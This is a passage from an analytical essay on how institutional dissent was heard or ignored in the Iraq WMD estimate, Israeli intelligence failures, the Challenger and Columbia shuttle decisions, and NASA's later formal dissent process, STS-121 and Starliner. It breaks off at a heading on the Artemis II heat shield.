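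Few members of Congress seem to have studied the dissents before voting on the war. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the five-page summary. The CIA released a public version on 4 October 2002, a week before Congress authorised the war. It mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but it didn't name their agencies or explain that these specialists included the government's centrifuge experts. It also omitted INR's doubt about the whole nuclear programme.

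It is less clear whether the objection reached the president. In July 2003 a White House official told reporters that neither Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had read the entire estimate. But Bush also received a one-page summary, and Murray Waas reported in *Insulating Bush* (2006), an article for National Journal, that the summary included the Energy Department's and INR's view of the tubes. If so, Bush was told of the objection, but he didn't have to act on it. A sentence reporting that most agencies believed one thing and two believed another gave him little reason to, unless he knew that the two included the people who understood centrifuges.

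The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) that most of the major key judgments were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. It sided with INR on the nuclear programme and concluded that the information available at the time indicated that the tubes were for rockets. The committee blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, which led analysts to read ambiguous evidence as confirmation. It found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments, though some Democrats on the committee thought this understated the pressure.

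A resolution mechanism could have handled the dispute about the tubes, since engineers could compare them with Iraqi rockets. The agencies had a joint committee for technical nuclear questions, but it had not settled the matter when the estimate went out. International inspectors investigated the tubes after returning to Iraq that November. On 7 March 2003 their head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets. The invasion began less than two weeks later. When he spoke, American troops were already in place and the administration had publicly committed itself, so the finding came too late to have much chance of changing the decision.

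INR's objections had more effect when it made them as comments on a draft. Before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the Security Council in February 2003, INR reviewed his speech and marked 38 claims as weak or unsubstantiated. According to the Senate committee, the drafters removed or changed 28 of them. Powell had a personal stake in the speech's accuracy, and his staff had to decide about each claim before he spoke. However, he kept the claim about the tubes, telling the Council that most American experts thought they were for centrifuges, though he admitted there was controversy.

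The dissenting agencies, including INR, shared the other agencies' mistaken belief that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A senator who read every dissent would still have believed in those stockpiles, and might have voted for war because of them. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the war happened because people didn't read the dissents.

The agencies later changed how they present disagreement. The opening paragraph of the published judgments from their 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme stated which conclusion the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council held with less confidence than the other agencies, and why. Putting a dissent alongside the conclusion makes it harder to miss, although the reader still doesn't have to answer it.

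### Israel's devil's advocates

Israel's military intelligence learned the danger of ignoring warnings in 1973. At the start of October, a young intelligence officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote two papers arguing that an Egyptian military exercise might be cover for an attack. His superior in Southern Command didn't pass them on. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, and a commission of inquiry blamed the intelligence directorate for clinging to a theory that Egypt would not go to war before it had better aircraft and missiles.

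The directorate then set up a small unit to argue against its own assessments. Israelis call it *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, explains in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) that experienced officers write papers contradicting the analysts, and that these go straight to the director of military intelligence and the main decision-makers. Any analyst who disagrees with a superior may also write a "different opinion" memo. In principle this is a stronger system than the State Department's, because somebody has the job of dissenting and doesn't have to risk a career to do it.

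Hamas attacked from Gaza on 7 October 2023, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israeli news outlets have reported that the head of the devil's advocate unit circulated papers in the preceding weeks that challenged the prevailing view that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet. The papers are not public, and nothing published so far shows that the unit went beyond questioning this view to predict an invasion.

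The most specific warning came from an analyst outside the unit. In the New York Times article *Israel Knew Hamas's Attack Plan More Than a Year Ago* (2023), Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported that Israel had obtained a Hamas battle plan of about 40 pages and code-named it "Jericho Wall". The plan was to open with rockets, use drones to knock out the cameras and automatic guns along the border, and send gunmen through the fence to overrun towns and military bases. Hamas followed the plan closely when it attacked.

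In July 2023 a veteran analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, noticed that Hamas had just spent a day training for something that closely resembled its plan for attacking Israel. She wrote to colleagues that Hamas was preparing for a war, not just a raid on a village. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza praised her work but called the scenario "totally imaginative" and advised everyone to wait patiently. The analyst rejected that description and reminded her colleagues of the 1973 war.

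The analyst did get a reply in the same email discussion from the colonel, who had read her argument. But he belonged to the organisation whose assessment she was disputing, and his view prevailed. Nobody was required to take the disagreement to someone more senior, or to work out what Hamas would have to do to change the colonel's mind. Bergman and Goldman found that the battle plan had circulated widely among military and intelligence leaders, but they could not establish whether Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had seen it.

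Netanyahu did receive other warnings. The head of the research division, Amit Saar, wrote to him in March and July 2023 that Israel's enemies saw the country's internal conflict over the courts as an opportunity. After the letters became public, Netanyahu's office replied that they contained no warning of an attack from Gaza, and that the intelligence agencies had consistently told him Hamas was deterred. These accounts can both be true, because Saar was mainly worried about Iran and Hezbollah, and his general warning of danger did not include a recommendation to move troops to the Gaza border.

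The army's own inquiries, published in February 2025, found that it had believed for years that Hamas preferred running Gaza to fighting a major war. Planners had expected a ground attack to cross the border at eight points at most, but Hamas attacked along more than 60 routes. Intelligence officers had treated the captured plan as an aspiration that Hamas couldn't carry out. In November 2025 a panel of retired officers under Sami Turgeman judged several of these inquiries inadequate and criticised the army's handling of Jericho Wall. The official account of who dismissed the plan is therefore probably incomplete.

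Unlike the Americans, the Israeli objectors had no scheduled decision that their dissent could hold up. Congress voted on Iraq on a known date, and a senator could in principle have refused to vote until someone explained the dissent about the tubes. Israel's mistake was to keep a thin defence on the Gaza border, which it did every day without anyone having to approve it. The analyst was objecting to an assumption, and no commander had to meet to accept or reject her argument before the army could carry on.

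A permanent devil's advocate may also be easy to ignore, as George Ball was, because everyone knows its job is to disagree. That is a plausible explanation for why the unit was ignored in 2023, but outsiders can't test it without knowing how many alarms the unit had raised before and how many were false.

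## Challenger and Columbia: objections that never reached the decision

Space shuttle engineers had a scheduled decision to object to, unlike the Israeli analyst who warned about Hamas. Before each launch, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and three levels of NASA managers reviewed the certificates. NASA launched Challenger in January 1986 after engineers argued against it. In January 2003, other engineers asked for pictures of damage to Columbia's wing, but NASA didn't take them. Each shuttle was lost with its crew of seven.

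### The seals and the early warnings

Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was a stack of steel cylinders. A pair of rubber O-rings, about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint. At ignition, the pressure inside bent the joint and widened the gap the rings had to fill, all within about 600 milliseconds. If the first ring was too slow to fill the gap, burning gas got past it and the second ring had to stop the gas. But the bending also lifted the second ring off its seat. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, thought the second ring would probably work as a backup in the first 170 milliseconds but probably not after 330.

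Rubber stiffens in the cold, so a cold ring springs back more slowly. In March 1985 Thiokol engineers squeezed a ring between two plates and then pulled the plates slightly apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. Roger Boisjoly recalls in *Pre-Disaster Background* that Thiokol's engineering managers thought the results too sensitive to release. NASA saw them that July.

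Some NASA engineers had objected to the joint before any shuttle flew. John Miller, a branch chief at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, signed memos attacking the design in January 1978 and January 1979. In the second he called Thiokol's defence of it "completely unacceptable". The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident in 1986 could find no reply. A duty to answer, like the one in the State Department's Dissent Channel, would have helped most at this stage, when NASA still had two years to change the joint before the first flight.

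Boisjoly wrote his own memo on 31 July 1985, after a flight came back with one ring burned through and its backup damaged. He addressed it to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, and Boisjoly's manager countersigned it. In the memo, which the Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials* reproduce, he warned that a similar failure in one of the main booster joints could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a full-time team to fix the seals. Thiokol formally set one up within about two weeks, but the team struggled to get staff and equipment. Boisjoly complained in writing in October and never got a reply.

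In this memo, Boisjoly did not ask Thiokol to stop flying or mention temperature, though people often remember it as a warning against the Challenger launch. That August, managers from Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters about all the seal damage so far and concluded that it was safe to continue. In December Thiokol asked NASA to drop the problem from its list of open items, although nobody had fixed it. When the commission asked why, a Thiokol engineer answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

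### The night of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida would be about 26°F at launch time. The coldest previous launch, a year earlier, had been with the rings at 53°F, and Boisjoly had found a lot of soot behind the seals afterwards. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed what happened next from testimony (times are Eastern):

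1. At 5:45 p.m. Thiokol raised its concerns in a first telephone conference. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager, took this as advice to delay and suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into, and decided not to tell Aldrich.
2. At 8:45 p.m. a larger conference began, and the engineers went through 14 hurriedly prepared charts. Lund recommended not launching with the rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president who signed for the boosters, said he couldn't recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.
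3. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him, but that he wouldn't launch over the contractor's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, disputed the engineers' reading of the data. He also complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that under it NASA might have to wait until April.
4. At about 10:30 p.m. Thiokol asked for five minutes in private and took half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with photographs and a sketch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers.
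5. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out reasons for launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly wrote in a case study for the Online Ethics Center that he was too upset to remember the question.
6. Kilminster signed the recommendation, which Hardy had asked for in writing, and faxed it to NASA.

At about 11:30 p.m. Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the weather where ships were waiting to recover the boosters. They didn't mention the seals, which Mulloy considered a matter settled at his own level. Aldrich testified that he had known nothing of Thiokol's objection, as did the launch director and Jesse Moore, the official at the top of the approval chain. Challenger took off at 11:38 the next morning. The seals in a joint of the right booster failed, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight.

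Hardy's promise not to launch over Thiokol's objection gave the company something close to a veto, but it was held by Boisjoly and Thompson's managers, not the two engineers, and the managers gave it up. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, has said that he refused to sign the recommendation. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature. If McDonald did refuse, his non-concurrence had no effect, because NASA needed only Kilminster's signature.

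On his page, Kilminster conceded that the rings would be 20°F colder than ever before, that they would take longer to seat and that more gas might get past them, but he still recommended launching. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly counts seven of the page's statements as arguments against the launch. Kilminster described the risk as acceptable on engineering grounds and left out that his engineers disagreed, so the page wasn't a named risk acceptance. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, saw it at about 5 a.m. He had heard that some people at Thiokol had first wanted to wait for 53°F, but he took the signature to mean that they had settled the matter.

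### What the charts left out

People at Marshall quickly found a weakness in the argument from Boisjoly's side. The chart of ring temperatures covered four ground tests and only two past flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F, and gas had got past the rings on both flights. Boisjoly answered that the soot from the colder flight was much worse, but when NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

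The managers compared temperatures only among flights with damaged seals. There were seven of these, scattered between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident added the undamaged flights:

| Ring temperature at launch | Flights with seal damage | Flights without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

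If temperature made no difference, the chance of the seven damaged flights including the four coldest would be about 1 in 300. Somebody with the right list of flights could have worked this out on paper that evening.

The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis in the Journal of the American Statistical Association in 1989. They used data from the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered and fitted a curve relating temperature to the chance of damage in each joint. They then estimated how often damage would lead to disaster. They put the probability of a catastrophic seal failure at 13% or more for a launch at 31°F, and at about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F.

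The 13% is quite uncertain because the estimate extends the curve 22 degrees below any flight in the data, but the direction of the temperature effect is not. In *Visual Explanations*, Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, blamed the engineers for not plotting all the flights on one graph. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues defended them in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002). The engineers had been asking for more data on cold seals since October, and they had only a few hours to prepare the charts. Both points seem fair. The missing graph explains why the argument failed to persuade, but NASA didn't normally require a contractor to win an argument to stop a launch.

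Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but the night before the launch it found itself trying to prove that the motor wouldn't work. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. No honest engineer could have proved it, because even with a 13% chance of disaster the launch would probably have succeeded. Marshall was in effect asking for proof of something that was probably false. Boisjoly didn't think failure was certain either. The next morning he told colleagues he hoped the shuttle would come back safely with its seals burned almost through, so that someone would finally stop the flights.

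### Would Aldrich have stopped the launch?

The launch director, Gene Thomas, told the commission that he wouldn't have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that informed officials would have gone ahead. But Thomas testified after seven people had died, when few officials in his position would have said anything else. Hardy's statement is better evidence because he made it before the accident, to people who wanted to launch.

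Another objection that morning did reach Aldrich. Ice had formed all over the launch tower, and Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, worried that pieces might hit the heat-resistant tiles. Rocco Petrone, the head of Rockwell's shuttle division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood Rockwell thought it wasn't safe to launch. At the 9 a.m. meeting, one of them said Rockwell couldn't assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich took this as a caution about a small extra risk. NASA's engineers had calculated that the ice would miss, and he went ahead with the launch.

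The commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and the decision to launch questionable. The ice turned out not to matter, but the episode is a reason to doubt that Aldrich would automatically have stopped the launch over the seals. Hearing "some people at Thiokol were worried, but the company now recommends launch" might not have been enough. He would have needed to hear that the engineers still opposed the launch and that their managers had overruled them.

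### Columbia's wing

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. The next day, engineers reviewing film of the launch saw a large piece of insulating foam break off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Analysts estimated that the foam struck at about 500 miles per hour. The engineers couldn't see exactly where it had hit, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* describes three requests for outside help. The chair of the photo analysis group made the first to a shuttle manager on 17 January. On 21 January, a contractor's manager passed on a request from his engineers. Later that day, Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, emailed his own engineering managers: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

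By the morning of 22 January, two managers had already informally asked the Defense Department about getting pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the team running the mission, heard about it that morning and asked several senior people whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. None did, and she had NASA call off the effort. She never asked Rocha's team, and later said she hadn't known the team wanted pictures.

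A contractor's manager then told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked team members what that meant, most shrugged. The team wanted the pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but had to show that it was bad before it could get them. The investigators concluded that the engineers had to prove the situation unsafe, "a reversal of the usual requirement to prove that a situation is safe". Lund had described the same reversal 17 years earlier.

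Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and reminding his managers of the NASA safety posters that urged staff to speak up. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but didn't send it, because he didn't want to jump the chain of command. The next day someone in mission operations offered to try to get the pictures through her own channels, but he declined. He thought the managers had already decided and that he couldn't change their minds without better data.

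Rocha's opinion changed after he wrote the email, which short accounts of the accident usually omit. His team used a computer model designed for debris hundreds of times smaller than the piece that hit Columbia. The model predicted damage deeper than the tiles, but the engineers discounted this because it usually overestimated damage. On 24 January they told a crowded room that there were large uncertainties, but that they had found no threat to the flight. Ham heard a short spoken summary an hour later and repeatedly asked for confirmation that the damage would only mean repairs after landing. Two days later, after talking to the Boeing analysts, Rocha wrote to his managers that the last case studied posed no safety problem either.

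On 27 January an engineering manager called Rocha and several colleagues together and asked whether they agreed that the flight was safe. They did, though they knew that most of the damage team and most of the centre's structural engineers still wanted the pictures. The damage team had spent most of its time on the tiles. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, after hot gas entered a hole that the foam had made in the wing's leading edge.

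Even if managers had seen the hole, they would still have needed a way to save the crew. Ham said on 21 January that there wasn't much anyone could do about damage. After the accident, NASA studied the possibility of a rescue at the board's request. It concluded that a rushed launch of another shuttle, Atlantis, might have reached the crew in time if managers had confirmed the damage within about the first week and nothing had gone wrong. The request of 17 January was early enough for that. By 22 January, the seventh day of the flight, the time had nearly run out, so a procedure that took even a few days to consider Rocha's complaint would probably have been too slow.

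### Three explanations

The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed decision process. Marshall's managers tended to keep problems to themselves, and Thiokol's managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. On this account, a fairly simple remedy is to send the engineers' objection straight to Aldrich and Moore. That might well have delayed Challenger's launch if the objection had gone up automatically. Boisjoly probably wouldn't have sent it himself, because he believed he had already objected and lost. He told the commission that he had had his say and respected management's right to decide. Rocha believed the same of his own objection, and said something similar about his unsent email.

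In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had gone through a "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a departure from what they expected because nothing terrible has followed from it. The designers hadn't expected hot gas to touch the O-rings at all, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found one partly burned. They worked out how much burning a ring could survive, and each later flight that came back safely seemed to confirm that there was a safety margin. In Vaughan's account, hardly anyone broke a rule. By January 1986 people at Marshall knew about the damage but considered it normal, and because they expected numerical evidence, Boisjoly's argument from photographs of soot seemed to them like a hunch.

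The testimony offers good support for Vaughan's account. Mulloy agreed that the standard for acceptable damage had risen as the damage got worse. In July 1985 Marshall formally barred further launches until someone dealt with the seals, and Mulloy then waived the bar for six flights in a row. But Aldrich and Moore didn't know about the waivers, which also supports the commission's explanation. The two accounts differ most on when a dissent procedure would have helped. If Vaughan is right, the night before a launch was very late, because the objectors themselves had spent years approving flights with damaged seals. A procedure would have had to force an answer to Miller's memos in 1979, or require a fresh argument each time Mulloy waived the bar.

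Columbia fits Vaughan's account better. Foam had hit shuttles many times, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. But they knew it was dangerous. On 21 January Ham privately called the argument for flying after an earlier foam loss "lousy". The next day she asked colleagues whether foam was too light to endanger a shuttle. One wrote back "NO" and explained how it could destroy one, so she would have learned nothing new from another message that foam was dangerous.

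The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced the accident to NASA's history and culture, including barriers that "stifled professional differences of opinion". It found that the communication problems of 1986 had persisted. After Challenger, NASA had created a headquarters safety office, but safety staff elsewhere still relied on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. During Columbia's flight, safety staff attended the meetings but raised almost no questions. Members of Rocha's team told investigators they had feared ridicule if they pressed harder.

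Columbia is the strongest evidence against relying on a dissent procedure alone, because NASA thought it already had one. NASA officials told the accident investigation board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the board found that this wasn't true in practice. The board put more emphasis on giving an independent safety body the power to halt a flight. NASA later adopted a formal dissent process as well.

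All three explanations rely on hindsight, because investigators had little reason to look for mistaken warnings about the more than 100 flights that returned safely. The commission's table of seal damage avoids this problem because it includes flights without damage, and NASA had nearly all of that information before the launch. Nobody has a comparable table for the foam.

For Columbia, a vote would have made the situation look better than it was. The manager who polled the engineers on 27 January got a unanimous and honest answer, and a formal record would have shown it as agreement that the flight was safe. If he had asked what they still wanted to know, they would probably have told him about the pictures they wanted.

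## NASA's formal dissent process after Columbia

After the loss of Columbia, NASA set up a formal process for resolving disagreements. Staff can take a disagreement past their managers, as far as the Administrator, who runs the agency. Today, an engineer who wanted pictures of a damaged wing could insist on a ruling, although it might not come in time.

### How the procedure works

Under NASA's rules for spaceflight projects, a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. Formal dissent is for substantive disagreements that the dissenter thinks higher managers need to review. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007), a training presentation, called formal dissent "a big deal" and gave examples of remarks that don't qualify, such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it."

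1. The dissenter specifically asks for the formal process.
2. The dissenter and the other side write a joint document. It covers the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, the likely consequences, and what each side recommends. A representative of each side approves it.
3. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. In an emergency they can present the dispute orally and write it up afterwards.
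4. The manager decides and documents the decision. The dissenter gets a copy, and the decision goes into the project's records.
5. A dissenter who is unhappy with the result can appeal to the next level, and eventually to the Administrator.

In its governance handbook, NASA (2020) also requires anyone who rejects a dissent to explain why to the person who raised it.

NASA requires both sides of a dispute to write it up together, whereas a diplomat who uses the State Department's Dissent Channel writes alone. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ's*, programmes that had tried this found that writing a dispute down made it less personal and often settled it before it reached a higher manager. A joint account might have helped with Columbia, because both sides would have had to write that nobody knew exactly where the foam had hit.

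The rules set no deadline. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach report that Nigel Packham, a NASA flight safety manager, helped with two dissents that took between four and seven months and knew of at least two that had reached the Administrator. Only the oral version of the process could have been quick enough for Columbia's flight.

NASA usually puts a disputed decision on hold. But a manager may "proceed at risk" during the dispute if she thinks that is best for the project, as long as she tells the next level of management up. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach describe this as accepting responsibility for the risk, though the rule doesn't require her to accept it in writing.

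NASA has stricter rules when the remaining risks endanger people's lives. The responsible engineering, safety or medical officials must formally concur, and the manager must formally accept the risk. The people who will take the risk, such as astronauts, must formally consent to it, or someone must consent on their behalf. This is close to named risk acceptance.

### Technical authority

The engineering, safety and medical officials whose agreement a manager needs are called technical authorities. The board that investigated Columbia recommended an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for a programme's cost or schedule. In *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a 2023 seminar at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner explain that the agency first tried a system of special warrant holders, then moved to something more like Goddard's existing arrangement,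 in which engineering and safety staff have their own managers and funding, separate from the project's.

Technical authorities get their power from the Administrator, through the chief engineer, the safety chief or the chief medical officer. Their separate funding addresses a weakness the Columbia investigators found. They can raise formal dissents themselves, and they help others raise them. At Goddard, they are supposed to look for colleagues who may disagree with a decision, mediate, and guide anyone who files a dissent through the process.

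The technical authorities' independence has limits. A project manager has to agree to the appointment of the project's engineering authority and can proceed at risk over that person's dissent. The Administrator, who hears the final appeal, is also responsible for the agency's budget and schedule.

### From "dissenting opinion" to "formal dissent"

NASA used to call a formal dissent a "dissenting opinion". It changed the name in a June 2020 memo from Stephen Jurczyk, then the associate administrator, who wrote that the old term implied a dissent could rest on "something other than data" (NASA, 2020). The officials who proposed the new name had also suggested that each NASA centre settle its own dissents. NASA's leaders refused because that would have ended the right of appeal to the Administrator. Instead, they let centre directors ask for a faster hearing at headquarters.

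Asking for data makes sense in a technical dispute, but it could exclude some of the most important objections. Roger Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern about Challenger's seals, and Columbia's engineers wanted photographs because they lacked data. Boisjoly and the Columbia engineers could have given the "clear and sound rationale" that the governance handbook calls for, but a manager who took the memo's wording literally might still have told them to find data first.

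Hyde and colleagues were more worried about people who don't file a formal dissent. They describe "churn", which most often happens when a programme has accepted a risk and its engineers keep arguing, but nobody files one to force a decision. Making dissent sound more demanding probably doesn't help.

### Two refusals before STS-121

In June 2006 NASA was preparing the shuttle Discovery for STS-121, the second mission since Columbia. During the first mission, a one-pound piece of foam had come off the fuel tank, and NASA had since removed the part it came from. The tank still had 37 ice-frost ramps, lumps of foam over the metal fittings that held pipes and a cable tray in place. Engineers had discovered that cracks could form under this foam. They tested a new ramp design in a wind tunnel, but it failed, so senior managers decided to fly with the existing ramps until engineers had a better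 design.

The largest piece of ramp foam known to have come off in flight weighed 0.09 pounds. Computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away, and that one could do catastrophic damage if it hit the wrong place at the wrong moment. NASA classified the danger as "probable/catastrophic", meaning that catastrophic damage was probable at some point in about 100 flights. No shuttle had ever flown with a system in that category, according to *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006).

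Bergin's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* quotes a safety panel at the Marshall Space Flight Center that disagreed with Lockheed Martin, which built the shuttle's external tank. The company judged foam losses against a limit of 0.08 pounds, based on what its manufacturing process could achieve. The panel believed the shuttle could safely withstand only about 0.004 pounds. This is much like the normalization of deviance that, according to Diane Vaughan, preceded the Challenger accident.

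A two-day flight readiness review ended on 17 June. When the chairman, Bill Gerstenmaier, polled the board, everyone supported the launch except Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, whose votes were non-concurrences. Both men signed the certificate of flight readiness but wrote on it by hand that they were "no-go". They also wrote that they didn't object to the flight, because the foam didn't threaten the crew.

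The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overrode them and explained himself to reporters that afternoon. SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006) records his main reasons:

- **The crew had a refuge.** Foam couldn't stop Discovery from reaching orbit. If it damaged the shuttle, the crew could attempt repairs or wait on the International Space Station, which could support them for about 82 days. NASA expected to be able to launch Atlantis to fetch them in less than 50.
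- **The ramps had a good record.** The shuttles had made 114 flights with them, and the ramps hadn't caused either of the two losses.
- **Waiting had its own risks.** The shuttles would retire in 2010, with about 16 flights left to finish the station. Griffin didn't want to be cautious now and then have to rush six flights in the last year.

He also rejected the idea that a launch needed everyone's agreement. If it did, he said, NASA wouldn't need an Administrator and could "just make sure that no one is unhappy". He admitted that he would have had to think harder without the station as a refuge, and that he would try to shut down the shuttle programme if it lost another vehicle.

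O'Connor told reporters a few days later that he "was no go. Period." He said he did not appeal because he thought the foam endangered the shuttle but not the people in it, and because Griffin, who would have heard the appeal, had attended the review and formally accepted the risk there. NASA (2006) quoted a joint statement by O'Connor and Scolese that the agency was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open".

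The refuge was less secure than it sounded because the rescue shuttle, Atlantis, would have had the same ramps. O'Connor conceded that NASA wouldn't have time to redesign them before a rescue and would at least have a big discussion about whether to launch.

The two refusals didn't change the launch date, but they got the decision to Griffin, the right person to make it. Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme manager, said he had put the ramps at the top of the risk chart because he didn't think he should accept that risk on his own. Before Challenger, the booster manager had accepted a risk without passing it up. Griffin also had to defend his reasons in public two weeks before the launch, when people could still argue with them.

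If foam had destroyed Discovery, Griffin couldn't have claimed ignorance, and O'Connor and Scolese could have pointed to their handwritten notes. But their position was ambiguous. NASA's 2007 training doesn't count "I can live with it" as a formal dissent, and reporters struggled to understand how someone could be against a launch and not object to it.

### What a safe landing proves

Discovery took off on 4 July 2006 and landed safely on 17 July. This was the likely result even if the objectors were right. If "probable" meant an even chance of losing a shuttle to ramp foam in 100 flights, the risk was about 0.7% per flight, and Discovery had a 99.3% chance of avoiding such a loss. Someone who initially thought a risk of 0.7% and a risk of 0.1% were equally likely should, after the landing, put the chance that the lower figure was right at about 50.15%.

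Griffin's argument from 114 flights has a similar problem. If the chance of a loss in 100 flights was 50%, the chance of none in 114 was still about 45%, so the record hardly contradicted the classification he disliked. His argument about the crew was much stronger, and O'Connor and Scolese agreed with it.

The dissenters wanted NASA to redesign the ramps before flying. They had never predicted that this flight would fail, so its success doesn't show that waiting would have been a mistake. Likewise, Griffin's reasoning on 17 June would have been no worse if foam had wrecked Discovery and Atlantis had brought the crew home. Marshall's engineers did make one forecast that a single flight could test, which was that the ramps would lose foam four times. Photographs of the tank were a much better check on their models than the landing was.

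### A launch that waited: STS-119

In 2009, engineers' doubts delayed a shuttle launch. On a flight the previous November, a fragment had broken off one of the valves that fed hydrogen gas back into the fuel tank to maintain its pressure, and a fragment like that could puncture a pipe. NASA had already postponed the next mission, STS-119, several times when managers met on 20 February to review it. After nearly 14 hours, many engineers and safety officials still weren't convinced that the valves were safe, so the managers postponed the launch again.

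Engineers used the extra time to test what a loose fragment could do and to find a better way of detecting cracks in the valves. NASA approved the flight at a further review on 6 March, and Discovery took off on 15 March and returned safely. Nobody can know whether a February launch would have failed, but the delay was useful either way because managers learned more about the valves. A short delay in 2006 would have achieved less, since NASA didn't yet have a ramp design it trusted.

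The objectors got their way during the review, so they had nothing to appeal. Someone counting formal dissents could therefore miss one of the clearest cases of disagreement changing a launch.

### Starliner

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station on its first flight with a crew, a test planned to last eight days. Five thrusters failed during the approach, though four recovered in time for it to dock. NASA and Boeing argued all summer about whether the astronauts should come home in it. NASA brought Starliner back empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

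The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes the 312-page investigation report that NASA published in February 2026. The report's organisational findings came from 66 interviews. Some interviewees thought that strong personalities at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew programme were lobbying for the Starliner capsule, and investigators concluded that this discouraged dissent. One person compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill". Others remembered yelling. Some felt that NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove that it was safe. Engineers had made the same complaint before both shuttle accidents.

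Roulette, reporting on the same findings, quotes an official who said that "there wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution between the teams". NASA had had such a process on paper for years. One likely reason it didn't help is that people can formally dissent only from a decision that has been made. The Space Review reported rumours of formal dissents during the argument in August 2024, but officials said there was nothing to dissent from yet. Russ DeLoach, the safety chief, said he was trying to combat "organizational silence" and accepted that this might slow things down. Meanwhile the mission's managers published no agendas, so people went to every meeting in case the decision about how the crew would get home was made there.

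Despite the shouting, NASA made the cautious choice and flew Starliner home empty. The flight provided rare evidence of what the crew would have faced on board. A thruster on the crew module failed, leaving only one to do its job. If that one had failed too, anyone on board would have died. Starliner landed safely, so Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived the trip, but with no backup for the remaining thruster.

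The decision to launch looks worse, because thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed flights and tests before the first flight had shown that they might overheat. NASA accepted the risk without solving the problem, and the investigators concluded that it had in effect mischaracterised the risk's seriousness. Recording that a risk was accepted is of little use if the record misdescribes it. According to Aerospace America, the investigators found that NASA's wish to have two companies flying crews sometimes overrode technical concerns.

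These are anonymous recollections of a bitter argument, so they are probably somewhat unfair to the managers. Jared Isaacman, the Administrator who presented the report, was also criticising his predecessors. But the investigators had finished the report in November 2025, the month before he took over.

### The Artemis II heat shield

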